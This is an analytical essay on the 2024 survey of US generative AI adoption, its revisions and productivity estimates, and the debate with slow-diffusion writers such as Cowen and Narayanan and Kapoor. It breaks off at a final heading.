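# "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" and the Argument over Slow Diffusion

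## The 2024 survey and its comparison with computers and the internet

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In September 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which reported the first nationally representative survey of how many Americans use generative AI. They estimated that 39% of adults aged 18 to 64 did, and concluded that it was spreading faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet had. This seems to count against the slow-diffusion view, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold in different forms. On that view, AI will change the economy gradually because people and institutions change slowly even when a technology improves fast,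 and AI should take decades to spread, as earlier technologies did.

How far generative AI has spread depends on what "spreading" means. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a technology, and the survey measures it as the share of people who say they use it. Diffusion is the wider social process in which use spreads and deepens, and jobs, organisations and rules change along the way. Intensity of use is how often and for how long adopters use the technology, which the survey expresses as a share of work hours. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month and a programmer who keeps it open all day each count as one adopter.

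To explain why they start with adoption, Bick and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people took up better technologies faster, and that countries that adopted technologies quickly and intensively also tended to grow faster. If that pattern holds for generative AI, an early count of users gives some indication of how large its economic effects will be.

### How the survey works

The data come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey that began in 2020 to follow the labour market during the pandemic. Its designers modelled it on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey from which the US government calculates the monthly unemployment rate. They run the RPS in the same weeks as the CPS and, where practical, reuse the CPS questions word for word, so they can check their results against a much larger official sample.

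The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample of the population. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, runs the panel, which has about 15 million people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for money. For the first version of the paper, the authors paid Qualtrics $6.90 per completed questionnaire. The respondent got 30 to 50% of that for about ten and a half minutes' work. Qualtrics aimed its invitations so that the sample would resemble the country in sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, region and household income. It dropped people who rushed through or would not promise to give their best answers. A pilot in June 2024 collected 2,551 responses, and the full waves in August and November collected 5,014 and 5,329. After exclusions, the two full waves left 9,742 people, of whom 6,951 were employed.

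These quotas brought the sample close to the population, with some gaps. In the pooled waves, 32.9% of respondents had no more than a high-school education, against 37.1% in the CPS. The sample also had too few 18-to-24-year-olds and too many unemployed people (8.0% against 3.2%). "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" corrects for this by giving some respondents more weight than others, using a procedure called raking. Raking scales the weights until the sample matches the CPS on one characteristic, such as education, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the procedure repeats until all the characteristics match at once. The targets include employment status and occupation. Occupation matters because the unweighted panel had too many managers, who are among the heaviest adopters of AI. Weekly earnings, which the weights do not target, were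 close to the CPS even before weighting.

"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" bases its AI questions on the October 1984 CPS supplement, the first on computers. The 1984 question for workers was "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", with a matching question about use at home. The RPS version is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the team had also kept the order of the old questions, replacing the older technologies with generative AI.

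The survey does not copy the CPS questions exactly. Bick and colleagues explain that they ask about use "outside your job", where the CPS asked about use at home, because many people now work from home and many use AI on a phone. They leave out the word "directly", as the CPS did from 2001. They also begin with a short definition of generative AI, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask whether the respondent had heard of it before. In the 2024 waves, anyone who answered no skipped the other AI questions and was counted as a non-user, which later proved to be a mistake.

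### The 2024 rates and how far to trust them

In the February 2025 revision, which pools both full waves, Bick and colleagues report that 39.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, at work or elsewhere. Among employed people, 26.5% used it for their job, 22.9% had used it for work in the previous week, and 9.0% had done so on every workday. Use outside work was more common, at 33.7% of all respondents, but only 5.2% used it every day. ChatGPT was the most widely used product, at 28% of respondents, compared with 17% for Google's Gemini.

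The opening question ("Do you use...") sets no minimum level of use, so the past-week figure is a better measure of regular use, though it shows little about how much people used AI. "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" estimates that AI assisted only 1 to 5% of all US work hours.

People who join online panels may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, schooling and income, and weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, still name this kind of selection as the key potential concern about the survey.

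As one of two checks on its results, "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" repeated its AI questions in December 2024 in a second panel, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which a different company runs. Among its 4,698 respondents, aged 20 to 64, 40.7% used generative AI, and 27.1% of workers used it for their job. Both figures are within about a percentage point of the first survey's, so a quirk of Qualtrics is an unlikely explanation for the results. The match is much weaker evidence against selection bias, because both surveys reach people who answer questionnaires online. If such people are keener on AI than others, both surveys would overstate its use.

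The comparison with the Pew Research Center is more informative because Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, and the RPS waves of August and November put ChatGPT use at 29%. Counting people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up raises Pew's figure, while the earlier survey date lowers it. Pew's result therefore makes a very large bias in the RPS unlikely, but it does not rule out a bias of several points. It also covers only ChatGPT and does not test the accuracy of RPS respondents' answers about frequency or hours of use.

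### The comparison with the PC and the internet

"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" compares adoption speeds by counting from each technology's first mass-market product. For the PC, the count starts in August 1981 with the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet, it starts in April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network, NSFNet, and let the internet carry commercial traffic. For generative AI, it starts with ChatGPT in November 2022.

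Generative AI adoption was 39.6% after two years. Adoption of the internet was 20% after two years, and that of the PC was 20% after three, the earliest point for which the CPS has a figure. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the same authors' summary for general readers, published by the St. Louis Fed, reports that the internet took about five years to reach AI's level and the PC about twelve.

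The comparison with the internet is looser than the one with computers because the CPS did not ask about internet use until 2001. The early figures come instead from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which estimates access from subscriber numbers and counts people of all ages.

For the PC, "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" separates use at work from use outside it. About 27% of workers used AI for their job after two years, and 25% used a computer for theirs after three, in 1984. Outside work the figures are 34% for AI and 5% for the PC, so nearly all of AI's clear overall lead came from people using it in their own time. The work figures matter more for a dispute about economic output, and there the February 2025 revision finds AI "as fast as" the PC. One could argue that AI was slightly faster, since it had a year less to get there, but nobody asked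 about computer use in 1983, so the two can't be compared at two years.

The two technologies also spread among similar groups of workers. In 2024, 36% of workers with a bachelor's degree used AI for their job, compared with 18% of those without one; for computers in 1984, the figures were 43% and 20%. But men were more likely than women to use AI (29% to 24%), while women had been more likely to use computers (30% to 22%), largely because secretaries and other clerical workers got PCs early. AI use was also more even across occupations, ranging between 15% and 50% in every broad group, whereas in 1984 computer use was above 50% in three groups and below 10% in two.

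The result at work is sensitive to the choice of start date. Three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977. Counting from then, the 1984 survey falls in year seven, and the comparison becomes 25% of workers using PCs after seven years against 27% using generative AI after two. The near-tie at work becomes a wide lead for AI, and the overall gap grows too. The authors mention this in a footnote, so the PC start date they chose was the less favourable one for their headline result. But an earlier start date for the PC would call for an earlier one for AI as well, since programs that generated text and images were available before ChatGPT. The footnote also says that the authors chose their dates partly based on ChatGPT's answers to questions about them.

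The comparison is also limited because the 2024 data provide only one point for generative AI, while the PC's line runs from year three to year 22. That point shows the level of adoption but not how fast it was growing. Later survey waves have added points, and the overall adoption rate reached 54.6% in the 2025 update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (St. Louis Fed).

Bick and colleagues themselves note that the technologies differed in cost. Using a PC in the early 1980s meant buying expensive hardware, and using the internet meant buying a modem and a subscription, whereas many AI products are free or cheap and need no technical skill. They conclude that similar adoption at work does not imply similar benefits. An employer who bought a PC for a clerk in 1984 must have expected a fair amount from it, but an employee can open ChatGPT just to write one email. Narayanan and Kapoor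 later made cost part of their case against the comparison. Bick and colleagues add, however, that a low price may also help AI spread faster. This supports their case for rapid adoption, because if the cost of hardware slowed the spread of earlier technologies, its absence is a reason to expect AI to spread more quickly.

Low cost also changes who decides to adopt a technology. A Census Bureau survey found that only 5.4% of firms were using AI in February 2024, far below the share of workers who reported using it later that year. "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" infers that most of these workers had taken it up informally. In 1984, by contrast, the employer had usually chosen and paid for the PC on an office desk. So although about a quarter of workers used PCs in 1984 and generative AI in 2024, the PC figure is closer to diffusion in the full sense, where the organisation changes as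 well as the individual.

### Why the 2024 figures later rose

The paper exists in several versions, and people quote different numbers from it. The September 2024 version used only the August survey wave, and the February 2025 revision added the November wave. *Management Science* published *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* in 2026, with noticeably higher rates for 2024.

| Version | Adults using generative AI | Workers using it for work in the past week | Workers using it every workday | Work adoption compared with the PC |
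|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 working paper | 39.4% | 24.2% | 10.6% | "similar" |
| February 2025 revision | 39.6% | 22.9% | 9.0% | "as fast as" |
| 2026 journal article | 45% | 27% | 10% | "faster" |

The jump in the last row comes from a change in how the authors viewed the filter question, which asked people whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. All three rows describe 2024, and the jump does not reflect more people taking up AI.

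In August 2025 Bick and colleagues tested the filter with a randomised experiment, described in the article's online appendix. One group of respondents got the old sequence, which first asked whether they had heard of generative AI. The other went straight to the question about use, and those who said no then chose from a list of reasons that included never having heard of it. In the first group 79.6% reported having heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among these people, reported use was similar in both groups, so the filter had been screening out users along with non-users. Bick and colleagues suspect that some panel members guessed, correctly, that saying they hadn't heard of generative AI would shorten the questionnaire.

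"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" reweighted the 2024 waves to undo the effect, which added 5 to 6 percentage points to reported use. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer: 39.6% multiplied by 88.4/79.6 is 44%. The correction probably makes the comparison with the PC fairer, since the question about use came first in the 1984 supplement.

The correction assumes that the filter had the same effect in 2024 as in 2025. In support, "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" reports that awareness under the old sequence was almost the same in August 2024 (79.4%) as a year later. However, the February 2025 revision gave 74.5% for August and November 2024 together. Different weights may explain the discrepancy; if they do not, the filter's effect varied more than the correction assumes. The higher corrected rates also match Pew's less closely. ChatGPT use in the 2024 waves is now 32.3%,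 about five points above Pew's figure from earlier that year, though growth during 2024 could explain some or all of the difference.

In an October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues already reported 45% and 27% but still called work adoption "as fast as" the PC's. The journal article says "faster". The corrected data support the stronger word, with 33.3% of workers using AI for their job in August 2024 and 31.0% in November, compared with 25% for the PC. But most of that margin comes from the reweighting, so the claim that AI was adopted faster than the PC at work, and not only at home, depends heavily on one 2025 experiment whose results Bick and colleagues applied to the 2024 data.

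## From hours of use to a productivity estimate

Even an accurate adoption rate doesn't show how much of the working week people spend using AI. Bick and colleagues first estimated this in the September 2024 version of their paper, putting it at 0.5 to 3.5% of all US work hours. They assumed that generative AI made each of those hours 25% more productive and multiplied the two figures. This gave an estimated rise in labour productivity of 0.125% to 0.875%, a sevenfold range. They took the 25% from outside their survey, in which they had not yet asked people how much time AI saved them.

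### Why the range for hours is so wide

Respondents reported on how many days in the previous week they had used AI for their job, then picked a bracket for the time they spent using it on those days. The survey didn't ask for total hours of use, so Bick and colleagues combined these answers with each person's working hours to get a lower and an upper bound on the share of work time spent using AI. For example, if someone worked 40 hours over five days and used AI on more than one but not all of those days, for between 15 minutes and an hour on each day of use, the lower bound is two days at 15 minutes each, or about 1.3% of their working hours. The upper bound is four days at an hour each, or 10%.

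The eightfold gap comes entirely from the brackets, within which the days could differ by a factor of two and the minutes by a factor of four. Across all workers, the November 2024 wave gave a range of 1.3 to 5.4% of work hours. These are the lowest and highest shares consistent with the answers, not a margin of error in the usual sense. If people answered accurately, the lower figure would be right only if every user were at the bottom of both brackets, so the true share is very probably somewhere in between, though the answers can't be used to work out where.

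The 21.7% of workers who had used AI in the previous week spent between 6.0% and 24.9% of their work hours using it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* concludes that AI is an "integral part of their work routines". That seems fair at the upper bound, about ten hours in a 40-hour week, but the lower bound is less than half an hour a day.

The November range is higher than the one in the first version, but this is poor evidence that use grew. The share of workers who had used AI in the previous week was lower in November than in August (21.7% against 24.2%). The November survey also used finer brackets, with a single day of use as a separate answer. In August, "some but not all" workdays could mean a single day, so the lower bound had to allow for that. Both ranges predate the correction for the filter question, which would raise them by about a tenth if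 the users the filter hid were as active as the rest.

### From time saved to output

In the November wave, workers who had used AI in the previous week also estimated how many "additional hours of work" they would have needed to get the same amount done that week without it. A third said an hour or less, 26% said two hours, 20% said three and 20% said four or more. The average saving among users was 5.4% of hours worked, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, counting non-users as saving nothing, it was 1.4%.

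To turn saved time into output, Bick and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A covers everything else that affects how efficiently an economy produces. The exponent 1 − α is labour's share of production costs.

"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" first counts each hour saved as an extra hour worked, so a person who works 40 hours and saves two supplies 42. It then weights the hours by wages, assuming that pay reflects what an hour of someone's work produces. AI users earn more than average, so this raises the saving from 1.4% to 1.9%. Capital has not grown, so the extra labour has no extra machines or buildings to work with, and output rises by less than labour does. To account for this, the paper multiplies 1.9% by a labour share of 0.57, taken from the economist Daron Acemoglu,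 which gives 1.1%.

This 1.1% is the potential productivity gain, or how much output per hour would rise if workers put all the time they saved into more work. It is a one-off rise in the level of productivity at late-2024 rates of use, not an annual growth rate.

Bick and colleagues also work backwards to the gain implied for each hour of AI use. Using the midpoint of each person's bounds and weighting by wages, they estimate that AI assisted 5.7% of work hours. Dividing 1.9 by 5.7 gives a gain of 33% per hour of use, close to the 27% average from several randomised experiments.

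However, this check is only good if the midpoint is roughly right, and nobody knows whether it is. Without wage weights, workers save 1.4% of hours and use AI in 1.3 to 5.4% of them, which implies a gain of 26% to 108% per hour of use. A comparison between occupations suggests a smaller gain. Where workers spend ten percentage points more of their time using AI, they save only 1.7 points more, or 17% of the additional time spent using it.

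In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of 0.7%. He uses much the same multiplication, but starts from predictions of which tasks AI could take on, whereas Bick and colleagues start from reported use.

| Estimate | Share of work AI assists | Gain on that work | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.7% |
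| Bick and colleagues, using the gain from experiments | 5.7% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.9% |
| Bick and colleagues, using reported time savings | 5.7% | 33% | 0.57 | 1.1% |

The totals are close, but Acemoglu expected his 0.7% to build up over ten years, while the 1.1% reflects use two years after ChatGPT's release. Taken at face value, American workers were already saving enough time by the end of 2024 to exceed his forecast for the decade. That would be a serious problem for the slow-diffusion view if workers had estimated their savings correctly and used the time to do more work.

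### How well people judge the time they save

The survey's respondents could not observe the same week without AI, so they had to guess what difference it made. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how accurate such guesses are among programmers. They work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

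Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

An error of that size would turn the gain in the national survey into a loss. If AI makes an hour of work 33% more productive, a task takes about a quarter less time, a saving smaller than the 39-point error. Workers whom AI had slowed down also had no way to report it in the survey. The answers ran from less than one additional hour to more than four, according to the note on FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the official data series.

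Cowen objected to the trial's small sample, which is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the slowdown, whose confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The objection weakens the finding about self-assessment less, since even a 2% slowdown is 22 points away from what the developers believed. The choice of participants is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to other workers, because these developers knew their code extremely well and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues caution that AI may well be useful in other settings. Most AI users in the national survey were also using it for tasks other than coding. Writing communications ranked among the two most helpful uses for 39.5% of them, compared with 12.9% for coding.

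The experiments behind the 27% figure avoid guesswork because they compare people working with and without AI. Their average still gives a potential gain of 0.9%. But some of them used tasks that may overstate AI's benefits. In one, programmers with AI built a basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues consider that task unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to much of the models' training data.

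### METR's later results

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, AI cut it by 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect, but Becker, Rush and colleagues think both probably understate the benefit.

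Their reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial was therefore losing the tasks on which AI was likely to save the most time. So the 2025 slowdown is a bad guide to what coding tools could do a year later, even though the follow-up can't reliably measure the improvement.

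Its lesson about self-reports has held up better. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One likely explanation is that people take on extra tasks because AI has made them easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that has little use. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

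The national survey asks about the work people actually did last week. If some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick, the hours it would have taken by hand overstate the benefit. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff. It estimated that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks in those sessions, but treated these figures as soft upper limits on the productivity gain. In a sample of one person's work, tasks that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand.

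METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave everyone the same job, speeding up a script that trains a model, and randomised which AI model each person used. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the change of model alone. The pilot can't correct the 2024 estimate, because it covers one narrow task and compares two AI models rather than AI with unaided work, but it does show how quickly an estimate of time savings per hour can go out of date.

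### What happens to the saved time

Even accurate reports of time savings would not establish the 1.1%. Bick and colleagues assume that, after adjusting for pay, an hour of one person's labour can replace an hour of anyone else's, and they acknowledge that the gain would be smaller if it could not. For example, a firm whose analysts save time with AI may not be able to sell more until its warehouse staff, who hardly use it, can also handle more orders. But the estimate may also be too low, because the survey question covers only time and so misses any improvement in the quality of the work.

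Bick and colleagues' main warning is that workers may take the time they save as leisure on the job. Suppose an analyst finishes a report two hours early without telling anyone. The employer still pays for 40 hours and gets one report. The analyst is better off, but output per hour has not changed. Bick and colleagues think this could be common because most AI use at work was still informal, so they caution that the gain may not appear in productivity statistics "at least for now". For it to appear, employers would have to notice the spare time and either fill it with more work or pay for fewer hours.

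## The slow-diffusion arguments of 2025 and what they make of the survey

In 2025 the survey became evidence in a dispute over whether AI will change the economy within years or over decades. The case for years runs roughly like this:

1. People have taken up generative AI faster than almost any earlier technology.
2. The faster people take up a technology, the sooner it changes the economy.
3. So AI will change the economy much sooner than electricity or computers did.

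The first premise has good support beyond the survey. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 review by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares ChatGPT with household technologies such as electricity and the microwave. Among technologies that eventually reached 70% of US households, the time taken to do so fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If such trends had continued to 2022, ChatGPT would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. Measured by weekly users, it took just under two years and about two and a half. The review compares individuals with households, and Epoch estimated the number of American users from the US share of website visits, but those problems probably can't explain a fourfold gap.

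The second premise is weaker, and Epoch does not rely on it. Its review leaves open whether adoption will continue at this pace, and lists regulation, lack of know-how and the need to reorganise firms among the possible obstacles. Baily (2026) does argue from adoption to output, concluding that generative AI will raise productivity growth on three conditions: that it is widely adopted, prompts related innovations and keeps improving.

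Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, makes a bolder case in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The piece replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, and mentions the survey only when quoting their criticism of it. Alexander writes that AI appears to be "the fastest-spreading technology ever" and cites evidence from particular professions. One study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and in another survey 62% of programmers already used it for coding. He argues that slow-diffusion writers look at the most cautious institutions, but the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

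That is plausible where adopters compete directly, since a slow software firm can lose its customers to a fast one, but less plausible where everyone has to wait for the same regulator. Alexander's main argument doesn't depend on the whole economy adopting AI quickly, though, because the adopters that matter most in his scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. If AI companies can use AI to build much better AI, it makes little difference how often accountants use ChatGPT, and a national survey of workers can't show whether the companies can do this.

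### Cowen's bottlenecks

Cowen does not dispute the first premise. In September 2024 he posted the abstract of the paper by Bick and colleagues on his blog, Marginal Revolution, without comment. Five months later, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) wrote that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, that he expected AI to be faster, and that he was not pessimistic about what AI models could do. His doubts are about what happens after people start using them.

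He begins with the Baumol-Bowen cost disease. A lecturer today may teach no more students than one did fifty years ago, but universities must still pay lecturers enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen. Teaching therefore becomes more expensive relative to products like software and takes up a growing share of spending. National growth is roughly an average of growth in each sector, weighted by size, so the slow sectors pull it down more as they expand. This effect grows stronger the more AI raises productivity in the fast sectors.

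Cowen expects government and heavily subsidised sectors to adopt AI late or use it badly. According to the summary of a January 2026 interview in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he put the "perpetually sluggish" part of the US economy at around half of GDP. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth in the other half, for example, and nothing in the sluggish half, national growth would rise by about half a point.

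The survey counts against the idea that slow sectors won't adopt AI, because at least 15% of workers in every broad occupation were already using it in 2024. It counts less against the idea that they won't use it well. Cowen said in the interview that AI in these sectors brings marginal time savings and more leisure. "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" warns that its estimated gain might not appear in the statistics because of the same possibility.

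His second argument is that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. Suppose AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast. The US Food and Drug Administration would still have to approve each drug, so the number reaching patients would depend on how quickly the agency works. Other bottlenecks include energy supplies and employees who hate AI.

The O-ring model, Cowen's third argument, is a more extreme version of this. The usual model multiplies the quality of every step in a process, so one bad step spoils the result. If a job has five steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the whole job goes right 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Making one step perfect raises that only to 66%. Cowen uses a stricter form, in which the worst performer sets the level for everyone, and expects that humans will soon be the worst performers. Much of the extra intelligence in a better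 AI model would then be wasted, because the people working with it would limit the result.

The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built a formal growth model around such "weak links". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey calls the model a reasonable way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts it will change optimists' minds because nothing in it is specific to AI. The central question is whether people will remain a necessary step. If they do, better AI runs into the limits Cowen describes. If AI can take over the weak steps too, people may no longer hold up the process, though regulation or a power shortage still could.

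Cowen's last main argument is that US growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, despite enormous changes in technology. He advises against confidence in any forecast very far from that rate, though he admits that he cannot explain the pattern. The pattern counts against predictions of explosive growth, but it gives little reason to predict half a percentage point of extra growth rather than none.

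He nonetheless forecasts half a point a year, which he calls "very much a guess". That was still his central estimate in the January 2026 interview, though he considered a full point possible. According to the description of his May 2026 keynote, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. Jones also expects modest effects in the medium term, though he accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

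### From a one-off gain to annual growth

An economy that grows 2% a year is 1.81 times its original size after 30 years. At 2.5% it is 2.10 times its original size, about 16% larger than at 2%. This is why Cowen can say both that the world will be very different in a few decades and that many people won't notice huge changes from one year to the next.

The survey's one-off potential gain of 1.1% built up over the two years after ChatGPT's release, so it averages about 0.55 percentage points a year, which can be compared with Cowen's annual forecast. This is a rough calculation, and neither Cowen nor "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" gives the figure. It suggests that even if workers had turned all their saved time into output, AI would have been adding to growth at almost exactly the rate Cowen predicted. The same 1.1% already exceeds Acemoglu's forecast for the decade.

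Even Cowen's modest forecast that AI will add half a point to annual growth requires the gain from AI to keep rising, and adding users can raise it only so far. If every American worker had saved as much time as the average user did in late 2024 (5.4% of hours), the formula behind the 1.1% estimate would give a gain of about 3%. At Cowen's rate, AI would add that much in six years. New users may also save less time than early ones did, since the people with the most to gain have the most reason to start first. Any gain beyond 3% would have to come from each user saving more time, from extra investment, or from benefits the survey does not measure, such as better work and new products.

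### Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages

Depth of use is central to the other main version of the slow-diffusion view. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. It separates a technology's development from its spread and divides each into two stages. In *AI Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan assigned each stage its own kind of evidence.

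| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | Evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable AI | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | Companies turn capabilities into useful products | Costly errors in real use; know-how that nobody has written down | Trials of how much AI helps people |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Learning what the products are good for; changing habits | Surveys |
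| Adaptation | Organisations, norms and laws change | Institutional reform and collective decisions | Economic indicators |

Fast invention does not remove the limits on later stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe enough for real roads. The limits are tightest where errors are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already recognised.

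Electricity is their main example of slow adaptation. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing factories. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. An early survey of electric power in factories would have found many adopters but given almost no indication of when output would rise.

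Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an otherwise sympathetic summary of the essay, suggests that believers in fast change might respond that factories had to adapt to the electric motor, but AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to the job. Alexander makes a similar point when he compares using AI to consulting a paralegal or a staffer. This flexibility would considerably shorten the adaptation stage for work that one person can hand over and check. It would help less with changes that need several parties to agree, such as a new rule on who is liable for an AI's mistake.

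### Their objections to the survey

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the survey directly, objecting first that although 40% of adults used generative AI, their use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, "because most people used it infrequently". The paper's February 2025 revision, published before their essay, had already raised that range, but only to 1.3 to 5.4%, so their point still holds.

Their explanation for it is only partly right. Nearly four in five workers had not used AI for their job in the previous week, which alone makes the national share less than a quarter of the share among users. Light use among adopters may also explain much of it, but only if the true figure for users is near the bottom of its range of 6% to 25% of working time. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, comes closer to this objection by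 calling adoption "widespread but shallow". There, "shallow" means that fewer than half of workers use AI within most occupations and tasks, not that users spend few hours on it.

Alexander replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. He notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a fair objection to measuring AI's total influence in hours, but a weaker defense of the productivity estimate, which depends on how much working time AI saves. Alexander also predicts that hours of use will rise quickly, and there was already some evidence for this in 2025. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. The polls that Epoch AI had reviewed earlier were mixed. Gallup found that frequent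 use of AI rose from 11% to 19% between 2023 and June 2025, but Pew found little change in how often people interacted with it between 2022 and 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that the comparison with the PC ignores both intensity of use and the high price of a computer. They conclude that, depending on the measure, generative AI adoption may have been "much slower than PC adoption". These data can't show which was used more intensively, because the 1984 CPS did not record how many hours people spent at their computers and so has no figure to compare with the 2024 range. The missing data weaken the claim that AI has spread faster in any sense beyond the number of users, but they don't support the claim that it has spread more slowly.

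"The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" had already made the same point about price, that similar adoption does not imply similar benefits. This limits what the comparison shows about AI's value, but it does not contradict the claim that AI spread quickly.

### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with a guide to their essay. They argue that a company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion, in their view, depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. They gave several examples and said an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion was in preparation.

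Their most striking figure concerns "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, which is strong evidence that access alone does not produce use. However, the guide also reports that use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think, so users no longer had to. The example supports the distinction between deployment and use, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to use very quickly, without waiting decades for people to change their habits.

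Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. Alexander cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but its sample consisted of doctors who already used language models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, though for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up only slightly from 11% a year earlier, and this is a better measure than either headline figure of how much doctors used AI in medical judgement.

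The guide is less convincing on ChatGPT's growth. It points out that the famous chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months captures only curious early adopters, and that growth then slowed sharply, with about 200 million users a year later. But growth picked up again, to 350 million users in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. This was several months before the guide appeared. The number of paying users rose more slowly, from 6 million in January 2024 to 20 million in April 2025, so a shrinking share of users were paying for the best models. Both trends are consistent with a technology that was still spreading fast while most users stayed with the free version.

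### What would count against the slow-diffusion view

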